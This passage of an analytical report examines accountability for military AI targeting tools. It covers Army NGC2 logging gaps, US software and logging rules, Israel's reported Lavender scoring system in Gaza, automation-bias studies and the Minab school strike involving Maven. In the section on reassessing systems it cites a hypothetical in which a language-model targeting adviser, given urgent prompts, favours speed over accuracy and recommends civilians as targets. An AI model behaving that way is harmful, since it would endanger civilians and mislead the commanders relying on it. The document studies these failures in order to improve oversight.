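The memo is better evidence of an internal check that worked than of a safeguard that failed in service. NGC2 was a prototype, and Chiulli, who had formal responsibility for authorising it, warned of the problems within months of the contract, long before the division-wide test. The warning prompted repairs. It apparently did not harm Chiulli's career, since Chiulli became acting CIO after Garciga retired, according to GovCIO Media's *New Army Acting CIO Pushes AI From Enterprise to Tactical Edge*.

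However, the check came after the unassessed applications were already on the network, so whatever process should have kept them off had failed. Chiulli described an apparent rush to add capabilities "without actual oversight or process to do it". It is unclear whether the official could have stopped the September exercise if the repairs had taken longer.

Outsiders know about the problem only because somebody leaked the memo. Other prototypes may have had similar faults that officials fixed quietly or that nobody found. According to The Washington Times, a December 2025 draft of the annual defence act would have withheld half of NGC2's development money until the Army reported to Congress on the programme.

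The pressure Chiulli described persists. After the July 2026 test, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said the biggest risk was "not moving fast enough" (Terrill, 2026, *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale*). Speed and logging are compatible if developers build the log into the first version. Adding one later is harder because each application may record events in its own way.

### What American rules require teams to record

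In April 2025, before Chiulli wrote the memo, Garciga signed a policy on sending application audit logs to Army Cyber Command, but it covered business systems, not battlefield ones (U.S. Army, 2025).

*Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) sets a more detailed rule for civilian agencies. They must be able to identify from their logs who performed an operation, which items that person opened, changed or destroyed, and any change in their privileges. Agencies must also synchronise their clocks and keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. The rule excludes national security systems and certain other military and intelligence systems, so it would not cover the target-recommendation program.

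The Department of War approved its newest rule, an instruction on mission software, on 31 August 2026. Software teams must record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. This record goes into an evidence package with the software bill of materials, a list of components that must include third-party ones. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety.

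If a coding model rewrote the part of the target-recommendation program that checks each building against a list of hospitals, a person would have to approve the new code, and the record would identify the model that wrote it. The Army could then find other software the model had written if the model later proved prone to a particular mistake. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, notes that developers also remain fully accountable for such code.

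These records would help an investigator find out how a team built the program, but not why it recommended the clinic on a given morning. The instruction does assign US Cyber Command to decide which events cloud services and software platforms must log. Those logs are for defending networks, and the instruction does not specify whether they must include a model's outputs or what a commander saw.

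The instruction also exempts software funded as research or as a prototype until it enters acquisition or operational use. The NGC2 prototype of 2025 might have been exempt, depending on how the Army paid for it. Other teams can ask for exceptions, which have no time limit under the instruction.

None of these rules expressly requires the record in the table above. The rescinded White House framework of 2024 didn't either, although it called for procedures to report misuse. The Senate committee's defence bill would come closer to requiring such a record for weapons, but it is not law. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a Pentagon toolkit, includes a question about whether teams plan to track model versions and test results, which is much weaker than a rule requiring them to do so.

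### The limits of logging in war

A complete log can be too large to send over a poor radio link. Forty minutes of video at five megabits per second is 1.5 gigabytes. At 100 kilobits per second, it would take more than 33 hours to transmit, while a two-kilobyte text record would take less than a fifth of a second. Units could send the text and a hash of the video immediately, then send the video itself when they have a better connection. The vehicle-hunting drone could send a similar short record just before it attacked, unless the enemy had jammed its radio.

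Keeping every record is also impractical. Vought's memo replaced a 2021 rule that required civilian agencies to retain vast quantities of logs, which most found neither feasible nor worth the cost. An armed force could decide what to keep by risk tier, storing full images for recommended strikes and only brief records for supply forecasts.

If the enemy captures a tablet, its log of old recommendations would reveal what the army had seen, which sources it used and what its software tended to miss. One solution is to encrypt each record on the tablet with a public key and keep the only matching private key at headquarters, so that neither the user nor a captor can read the records. Sending more data by radio is also dangerous, because the transmissions can reveal a unit's position.

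Classification restricts even friendly investigators' access to records. If one input is a secret intercept, the whole record may become secret, even though most of it concerns an ordinary drone image and an officer's mouse clicks. Storing the intercept separately, with only a reference number in the main record, would let more investigators read the rest.

Logs may also identify the wrong person. An Army official told Federal News Network (2025) that the service might no longer know who its users were if it handed authentication to other organisations. Soldiers testing NGC2 had struggled to type long passwords with gloves on in moving vehicles, so the developers changed the system to let them log in once. If a second soldier then picked up the tablet, the log could record that soldier's approval under the first soldier's name.

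Someone must also have the right to read the records. Civilian agencies must provide logs on request to the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency after a suspected breach. The Pentagon's instruction requires only that "designated authorities" be able to audit the AI tools that developers use, and it gives no outside body access to records of a strike. If the unit that approved the attack on the clinic also controlled the log, it could decide what investigators saw. A separate command should hold a copy and be able to release it without the unit's consent.

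## Israel's Lavender system in Gaza: how commanders approved targets

Israeli intelligence officers used software called Lavender to find suspected militants in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. A good log would show how long an officer looked at a target before approving it, but no such records are public for Lavender. Most of what outsiders know comes from officers who spoke to journalists anonymously, and the Israeli military disputes much of it. As decision support, Lavender would rank at level 4 of Shanahan's hierarchy, below every weapon.

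### How Lavender scored people

The fullest account is *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender was trained on data about known members of two armed groups, Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said it then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for similar characteristics and gave almost every person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

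A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar system and gives examples of suspicious characteristics, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. In a war, many civilians often change phones or addresses because they have lost their phones or their homes.

Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. An officer whom the magazine calls B. said the list reached 37,000 people at its peak, but that its length depended on the threshold. Commanders pressed for more targets, and on days when too few people scored high enough, officers attacked people with lower scores. Lowering the threshold added more police officers and civil defence workers to the list. One source said the training data had included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants.

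Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list and alerted officers when those people entered their family homes. Three officers said the military used only unguided bombs, which could destroy the whole house, against the junior militants that Lavender had marked.

### What a 10% error rate means

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names and judged that Lavender had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90% of cases. According to the sources, the army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For a junior militant, they only had to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B. did this by listening to the person's voice and spent about 20 seconds on each target.

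If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no link to Hamas. Nobody has published how many people on the list the military attacked, so the number of wrongful deaths can't be calculated from this figure. The error rate also comes from a sample. If the sample held 300 names, the 95% margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names.

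The true figure could lie outside that range, because the sample measured accuracy at one threshold and officers later used others. For example, if 20,000 people scored above a high threshold and 5% of them were misidentified, the list would contain 1,000 errors. If a lower threshold added 17,000 people, 30% of them misidentified, it would add 5,100 errors and raise the overall error rate to about 16%. The result also depends on what the checkers counted as a link to Hamas, since they might have included a police officer who was not a fighter.

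Checking that the target was a man could not catch most of the mistakes the officers described. Lavender sometimes flagged relatives of militants, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. B. said the most common error occurred when a militant gave his phone to his son, his older brother or another man.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 180 names an hour and all 37,000 in about 206 hours. But B. reported doing only dozens a day, and 60 checks would take 20 minutes. The short review therefore looks more like a decision about what to check than a result of overwork. An officer who defended the practice said that it was not worth spending staff time on verifying a junior militant.

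### The ladder of authority

After accepting a name, officers had to estimate how many civilians the strike would kill. The estimate determined who could approve the strike. Kingsley (2024) describes four levels of risk in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a New York Times investigation based on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Level Zero allowed no civilian deaths, Level One up to five, Level Two up to ten and Level Three up to 20.

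| Date | Reported rule |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Officers approved many strikes only if they expected no civilian harm; the limit was sometimes five deaths and rarely ten or more |
| 7 October 2023 | Mid-ranking officers may risk up to 20 civilians in each strike |
| 8 October 2023 | All strikes together may endanger up to 500 civilians a day |
| 10 October 2023 | The daily limit ends |
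| 5 November 2023 | Officers need special permission to endanger more than ten civilians when attacking low-ranking militants who pose no imminent threat to Israeli infantry |
| Late January 2024 | Officers need special permission for nearly all strikes that deadly, except those on the most senior Hamas commanders |

Senior commanders also had to approve strikes too close to a school, health facility or other sensitive site, and they regularly approved them. Strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians needed approval from senior generals or sometimes political leaders, who allowed a few such strikes against Hamas leaders.

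Sources differ on how many civilian deaths were allowed in a strike on a junior militant. Some officers who spoke to +972 Magazine put the limit at 15 and others at 20, and B. recalled that it fell to five for a time before rising again. The NZ Herald reported that Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimony, gave a figure of about 15. All of these limits exceed American practice against Islamic State. Peter Gersten, a US general in that campaign, said that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command, and that the usual limit for a strike on a low-level commander was zero.

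The ladder is a tiered authorisation gate, and its upper levels brought the deadliest plans to senior officers. But who had to approve a strike depended only on how many civilians it was expected to kill, not on the strength of the evidence against the target. A mid-ranking officer could approve an attack on someone identified only by a Lavender score, with the same allowance of 20 civilian deaths as for a militant whom analysts had studied for months. If the person was a civilian, the attack had no legitimate target and no allowance could justify it.

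After 10 October, the approval process also did not limit the total number of civilians put at risk. Under the daily cap, officers could approve 25 strikes a day at the Level Three limit. Without it, they could approve 100 such strikes, putting 2,000 civilians at risk, and not refer any of them to a more senior commander. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, told the Times that officers might have misread the cap as a quota, which would be a reason to word it more clearly. Decisions about who went on the target list could also bypass the approval process. One source told +972 Magazine that they had personally added about 1,200 people to a tracking system because the number of attacks had fallen.

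The estimates were often poor. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what share of residents had left each one. Officers typically assumed that people had left each building at the same rate as the sector around it. On 16 November 2023, a strike aimed at a tunnel hit a house in Gaza City where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. If phone data suggested that 80% of the sector's residents had left, the model would have put about three people in the house, well within Level One. In fact, 52 people were sheltering there, and two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead.

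Officers could have discovered such errors by counting the dead afterwards, but 11 people involved in choosing targets told the Times that the military rarely tried to. From November, American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model. The conflict monitor Airwars recorded 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people in October 2023, almost five times its count for any comparable period elsewhere in the previous decade. That count covers the whole air campaign, so it can't show how many of the strikes began with Lavender.

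### The military's account and later evidence

The Israeli military (IDF) told *The Guardian* that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of people approved for attack. The IDF's directives require analysts to check independently that each target is lawful. Commanders must also weigh the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually, and the IDF said they did.

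A 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre is hard to reconcile with part of this denial. In footage obtained by +972 Magazine, the commander described software that rated Palestinians by their similarity to known militants, with staff choosing the threshold for an attack. The commander also stressed that people made the final decisions. The lecture did not name Lavender, so it may have concerned another system, though that seems unlikely.

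The Times investigation supports parts of both accounts. Its sources described Lavender as a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, much as the military had. But at least eight officers said the amount of checking varied between units. Some officers confirmed that someone was a militant only after overhearing them talk about a role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military replied that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

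The 20-second figure has weaker support than the claim that checks were sometimes minimal, because it comes mainly from B. It is also unclear how long the practice lasted. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that mass strikes on junior militants had stopped after the first week or two, around the time others said the army approved general use of the lists. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) argue that the reports of seconds-long reviews are probably wrong. Citing The Washington Post, they attribute the outcome to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders accepted under their rules of engagement. But a commander who accepts lower confidence may also accept a shorter check, so both explanations could be true.

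In April 2024, UN special rapporteurs condemned Israel's use of Lavender and the Gospel, a related system for buildings, according to OECD's *UN Experts Condemn Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Attacks* (2024). In autumn 2026, War on the Rocks (2026) reported that an independent UN commission and Amnesty International accused Israel of knowingly causing thousands of civilian deaths, partly through the reported use of Lavender. Israel denies this. As reported, the accusations don't establish how much checking each unit did.

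In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) argue that Lavender could in principle pass an Article 36 legal weapons review, because the problem is less the software than its use for targeting at great speed and scale. They also warn that soldiers may later use software for a purpose other than the one reviewers approved, which should prompt a new review. If +972 Magazine's sources are right, this happened with Lavender, which was an auxiliary tool before the war but whose output was effectively treated as an order two weeks into the fighting.

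### Do people defer to machine advice?

B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument for such software, because grief and anger also distort judgement, but it holds only if people can tell when the software is wrong.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as tail shape, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the picture hidden. After each answer, they usually received advice presented as coming from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as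 extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI thus seems to increase reliance on it. Skill at the task reduced that reliance. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was sometimes correct.

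Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the AI's advice.

| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
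| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row is the most relevant to targeting, because the first two mix trials with good and bad advice. Cadets were less than half as likely as the public to make an error by following the AI, but they rejected correct advice about as often. Rejecting correct advice can also kill people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

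Military training may explain the cadets' better results, but the study cannot prove it. The cadets also scored higher in practice (77% against the public's 52%), although the estimates in the last row adjust for this. The public took the survey in 2022, before AI chatbots became common. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the source of advice as extensively tested. That is sensible if the testing was good, but a label such as "90% accurate" could have the same effect on officers who do not know how the accuracy was measured.

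Even in the shortest trial in these experiments, participants had more information than B. had in his reported 20 seconds. They saw the aircraft, had a guide to its features and formed their own opinion before getting any advice. An officer who hears only a man's voice has almost no basis for disagreeing with Lavender. Kahn and colleagues also distinguish an individual's bias from procedures that tell staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. The practice that +972 Magazine's sources describe is mostly a procedural problem, so training officers to be more sceptical would have helped little unless the army had also changed the procedure.

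### Approval designs that improve judgement

The two experiments didn't compare ways of approving a target, so they can't show whether a second approver or a minimum review time would help. The best evidence on design comes from research outside the military. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the machine's output and verify it independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Approvers would therefore still need separate evidence even if the software explained its recommendations, as Panwar wants.

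For the target-recommendation program, independent verification could mean showing an analyst the drone images and intercepts before the program's label. The analyst would record an opinion, and a more senior officer would review any disagreement. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* similarly argues that other intelligence should corroborate a model's identification unless its certainty is near 100%, and hopefully even then. The Israeli units that insisted on overhearing a suspect discuss Hamas did something close to this. Comparing their error rates with those of the units that relied on Lavender's list would provide better evidence than any survey of cadets, but nobody has published the figures.

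Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. B. said that officers reduced their checks after Lavender proved right most of the time. To counter this, a headquarters could keep planting known clinics among the recommendations after testing ends and tell officers which ones they missed. It would need a safeguard against real strikes on those clinics.

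The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a set of recommended practices drawn up with 49 specialists, offers a useful test of whether a person has a real role in a decision. People must be able to understand and reasonably foresee what a system will do, deliberate and decide in time, and act in a way that affects its use. B. could in theory reject a name, but had little information for foreseeing or deliberating about an error. The project recommends setting limits on a system's use early in its development, keeping developers and users in constant contact, and training people at every stage. It also asks governments to turn these practices into their own concrete procedures. The recommendations are based on experience, and the project does not claim that experiments have proven them.

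The rank required to approve a target should likewise depend on the quality of the identification as well as on expected civilian deaths. A target supported only by a software score would then go to a senior commander, even if the building seemed empty. Lowering the score threshold should need approval at the same level, because one such decision can add thousands of people to the list.

Better checks would have slowed the campaign, though perhaps less than their critics would expect. Checking each of 37,000 names for ten minutes would have taken about 6,200 hours, or ten days' work for 62 officers on ten-hour shifts. The Times reported that hundreds of intelligence officers were looking for targets. Some names would have needed much longer, and officers would have had to repeat some checks as people moved. But if a junior militant was important enough to justify risking 20 civilian lives,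 ten minutes was little time to spend confirming the person's identity.

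## The Minab school strike: reporting and investigating an incident

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. The building stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been part of it. A few minutes spent checking a recent satellite image might have saved the school.

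US Central Command (Centcom) carried out the strike. Its staff prepared targets with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines data from more than 150 sources. As with the target-recommendation program, commanders use Maven to help choose targets but make the decision themselves. The fullest account of Maven's part in the strike is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. Its main sources are unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry.

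### How many people died

Several early counts were higher than later ones. Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers dead, according to *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore). In March the International Commission of Jurists (2026) put the total at 175 or more. OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026) gives a reported figure of 168.

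Minab's general prosecutor announced a final death toll of 156 in early April. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, breaks this down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Bloomberg counts more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

The prosecutor's figure is the easiest to check because it divides the dead into groups, but it comes from a government at war with the United States. A UN fact-finding mission also reported more than 150 dead, including around 120 children. Those figures came from Iranian officials, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, so they are not independent confirmation.

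### A school recorded as a naval base

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that Centcom officers set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The data still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images suggest that by 2017 the school was fully separated from the base, with its own walls and entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, and the school also had a website.

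At least one American analyst noticed the changes and, according to Bloomberg, logged them in 2019 or earlier in a system that had no connection to the main targeting database. The US military therefore had the information it needed, but the people choosing targets were unlikely to see it.

Officials may also have had a later chance to catch the error. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform repeatedly displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed their account.

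### What is known about the role of AI

The evidence about the old data is much stronger than the evidence about AI.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| US missiles hit the school | The UN mission and the military's preliminary findings, as reported; Washington has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| The target data were years out of date | The same inquiries, supported by satellite images |
| The site went into Maven and emerged as a recommended first-day target | Unnamed people involved in the Pentagon inquiry |
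| Some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials; Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault |
| A targeting platform warned that old intelligence needed checking | Three unnamed sources |
| An AI model mistook the school for a base | No published evidence |

The site was apparently misclassified as a naval facility before Maven used the record, so staff working by hand could have made the same mistake. But preparing a list of proposed targets used to take hours, and Maven did much of that work in several minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That pace left staff less time to notice the site's football pitch and question the classification.

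Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. This is hard to reconcile with CNN's account that officials bypassed warnings. Both could be true if the warnings were in a different program, or if the people who saw them weren't the people who trusted Maven. Staff who never saw a warning need better software or training, while staff who dismissed one need a rule that blocks the target until somebody has checked it.

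Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in intelligence. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said users often come to expect more from such tools than the contracts promise.

A team trained to look for civilians might also have caught the mistake. Hegseth had cut several of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90%, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and Centcom had decided not to involve its team in planning. Bloomberg's sources were unsure whether a review would have been enough. But the teams' work includes mapping the civilians around a target, so a review would at least have given somebody a reason to look at the building.

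### What the military has to report

American rules on civilian harm mostly concern who was hurt and whether US forces were responsible. A 2017 law, as enacted, required a yearly report to Congress listing the date, place, type and number of casualties of each operation that harmed civilians. A Pentagon instruction of December 2023 required commands to assess reports of civilian harm and decide whether US forces had more likely than not caused it. The military's preliminary finding in March seems to have met that standard.

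The Pentagon's Law of War Manual also treats after-action assessments and investigations as precautions for protecting civilians, Kwik (2025) notes in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*. The manual says forces should then act to reduce the risk of a repeat. In practice, after-action work is often understaffed, relies on incomplete data and focuses mainly on whether the attack achieved its military aim.

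None of these provisions expressly requires an investigator to record that AI was involved, and neither does the White House's June 2026 memorandum on AI. The Senate committee's proposed repository of failures would cover weapons, so it might not include Maven. A command could therefore report every death in Minab accurately without mentioning the software.

### From first statements to a finished inquiry

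Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. In public, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said on 2 March that the country would not deliberately target a school, and Hegseth said two days later that the military was investigating. Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* reports that by 6 March investigators thought US forces had probably carried out the strike. According to The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026), President Trump suggested that month that Iran might be to blame, because "other nations have Tomahawks".

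Hegseth announced a formal command investigation on 13 March. A general from outside Centcom led it, and Hegseth promised to share the truth "when we have it", according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. An outside general is better than one who had helped to plan the strikes. But Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, ordered the inquiry, so the command that chose the target also commissioned the investigation.

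A separate process, battle damage assessment, stalled after its first two phases, which establish whether an attack hit the intended target and what damage it did. Staff completed those phases within a week. The Defense Intelligence Agency usually conducts the third phase, which would have looked for the causes of the error. The Pentagon had still not authorised it in mid-July, according to CNN reporting relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026). The command investigation continued, and its staff interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

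Officials told Bloomberg in September that the investigation had been nearly complete for months. It found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI had contributed to the strike. In October, advisers to Hegseth told colleagues they intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Publicly, the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. It had apparently not released the report by early December.

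The military can disclose an investigation when it chooses to. After an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait on 1 March, the Army gave their families a report of nearly 400 pages. According to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), the report is heavily redacted, with more than 50 pages blanked out, but includes soldiers' statements that conflict with the Army's conclusion that it had made every effort to prevent casualties. A redacted Minab report could withhold intelligence sources and still describe how staff used Maven.

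The published accounts of the Minab inquiry mention no disciplinary action, but they do describe one change to the software. Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons to reject it, and these have already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the matter. The change is sensible, but nobody has published how many outdated sites it misses. Staff who already overestimated Maven's checks may now examine targets even less.

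### The UN mission and Congress

On 17 September the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It found that the school was clearly identifiable and saw no evidence of military use. The mission concluded that the United States had failed to update its databases or confirm that the building was a military target. It considered this reckless, not merely negligent, because US forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

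The finding of recklessness is the most contestable part because it depends on what people knew. Officials who dismissed explicit warnings about old intelligence would fit it fairly well. Officers who believed that Maven had checked the data look more careless than reckless, although somebody gave them that belief or failed to correct it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued more narrowly in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. That conclusion doesn't require proof of anybody's state of mind, and the satellite images strongly support it.

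The UN mission cannot prosecute anyone, though courts may use its findings. Congress has more power over the Pentagon but had not gotten it to publish the findings of its investigation either. Lawmakers demanded those findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). More than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth on 8 October with questions about Minab and later civilian casualties. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth that cites the strike and the dismantling of civilian-harm staff.

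The House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to submit the final report within 30 days of completing it, so the deadline would not start to run while the Pentagon says the investigation is continuing. The committee would receive the report but would not have to publish it. A fixed calendar date and a duty to release an unclassified version would be harder to evade. The Senate's draft also seeks to compel release, but the defence bill's future was uncertain in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Democrats have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon once they control both chambers in January.

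### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April, a few weeks after the investigation opened. The new version is unclassified, but the department has not published it, and the latest public version dates from 2018. Bloomberg reviewed the new text and described it in a June report carried by NDTV.

The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. A new chapter on the future describes systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, and suggests that the speed of war may require fully autonomous systems. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. The text calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not provide them.

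The revised doctrine also has new material on reducing civilian harm. The Joint Staff said the revision took several years, so Minab may have had little influence on it. According to the doctrine, AI will improve target data by comparing information from several platforms. Some targeting experts also hope for automatic checks against public sources such as Google Maps. Such a check could have helped in Minab if the map showed the school and a mismatch stopped the target from going forward.

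The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That statement describes current practice, so it does not conflict with the doctrine's new chapter, which concerns the future. It is also consistent with everything reported about Minab. Analysts, lawyers and commanders traditionally help review a target, but their review protects civilians only if somebody has current information about the site. A person who only monitored an AI system would need that information even sooner, because the system would act unless the person intervened.

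### Reassessing a system after an incident

Most legal rules call for a system to be reviewed again when someone changes it. Kwik, writing for the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, argues that this misses failures present from the start. In one of Kwik's hypothetical cases, hurried officers write urgent prompts to a targeting adviser built on a language model. The urgent wording leads the model to put speed before accuracy, and it recommends civilians as targets. People have learned something new about the software, but neither it nor its surroundings have changed.

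Kwik proposes iterative assessment, which has two parts. In iterative review, lawyers treat their approval of a system as provisional, collect data from its use and revise the approval when they learn something important. Iterative assessment in deployment is faster. Units track civilian harm and report it to their superiors and to other units that have the same system, and commanders take precautions before the next attack without waiting for a full explanation.

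The table applies this proposal and several existing rules to Maven after Minab. It assumes that the foreign rules cover software that only recommends targets, which is debatable.

| Rule or proposal | What triggers a new look | Effect after Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Substantial change to an approved autonomous weapon or its use | None, because Maven is not a weapon |
| Australian legal review | Adaptation or modification of a weapon | None until Palantir altered Maven |
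| British legal review | Change in a system's use or capability | None from the strike itself |
| Belgian legal review | Relevant new information after the review | A new legal review |
| Kwik's iterative review | New evidence from use, even if nothing has changed | Lawyers reopen the approval and may restrict Maven's use |
| Kwik's assessment in deployment | Reports of civilian harm | Commanders take precautions before the next strikes |

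The step in the last row would have made the most immediate difference. Kwik wants commanders to act on the broadest plausible explanation until they can narrow it down. After the Minab strike, that would have meant assuming any old site record might be wrong. Centcom could have suspended strikes on sites whose records nobody had checked recently, or required a new image of each, while continuing to attack ships and missile launchers it could observe directly. It is unclear whether Centcom did anything like this in the following days.

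Iterative assessment requires constant monitoring and staff to investigate harm, and the Pentagon has been cutting such staff. Kwik presents it as best practice rather than an existing legal duty, and accepts that it will not prevent the first accident. Kwik also designed it for failures that careful people could not have foreseen, which he distinguishes from errors caused by outdated intelligence. The Minab strike was an error of the second kind, since an analyst had recorded the changes years earlier. The proposal's system of reporting between units is more useful here. If Centcom had applied it to intelligence as well as to accidents, the analyst's note might have reached the people choosing targets.

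Outsiders still do not know whether an AI model or a simple filter put the school on the list of recommended targets, whether anyone at Centcom saw a warning about the age of the data, or how long each reviewer looked at the site. The full command investigation report is the most likely source of these details, if it includes Maven's log for the site. A summary that only repeated the phrase "over-reliance on AI" would not resolve the conflict between the Bloomberg and CNN accounts. If Maven did not record what it displayed, the investigators may have had to rely on the memories of the people who approved the strike.
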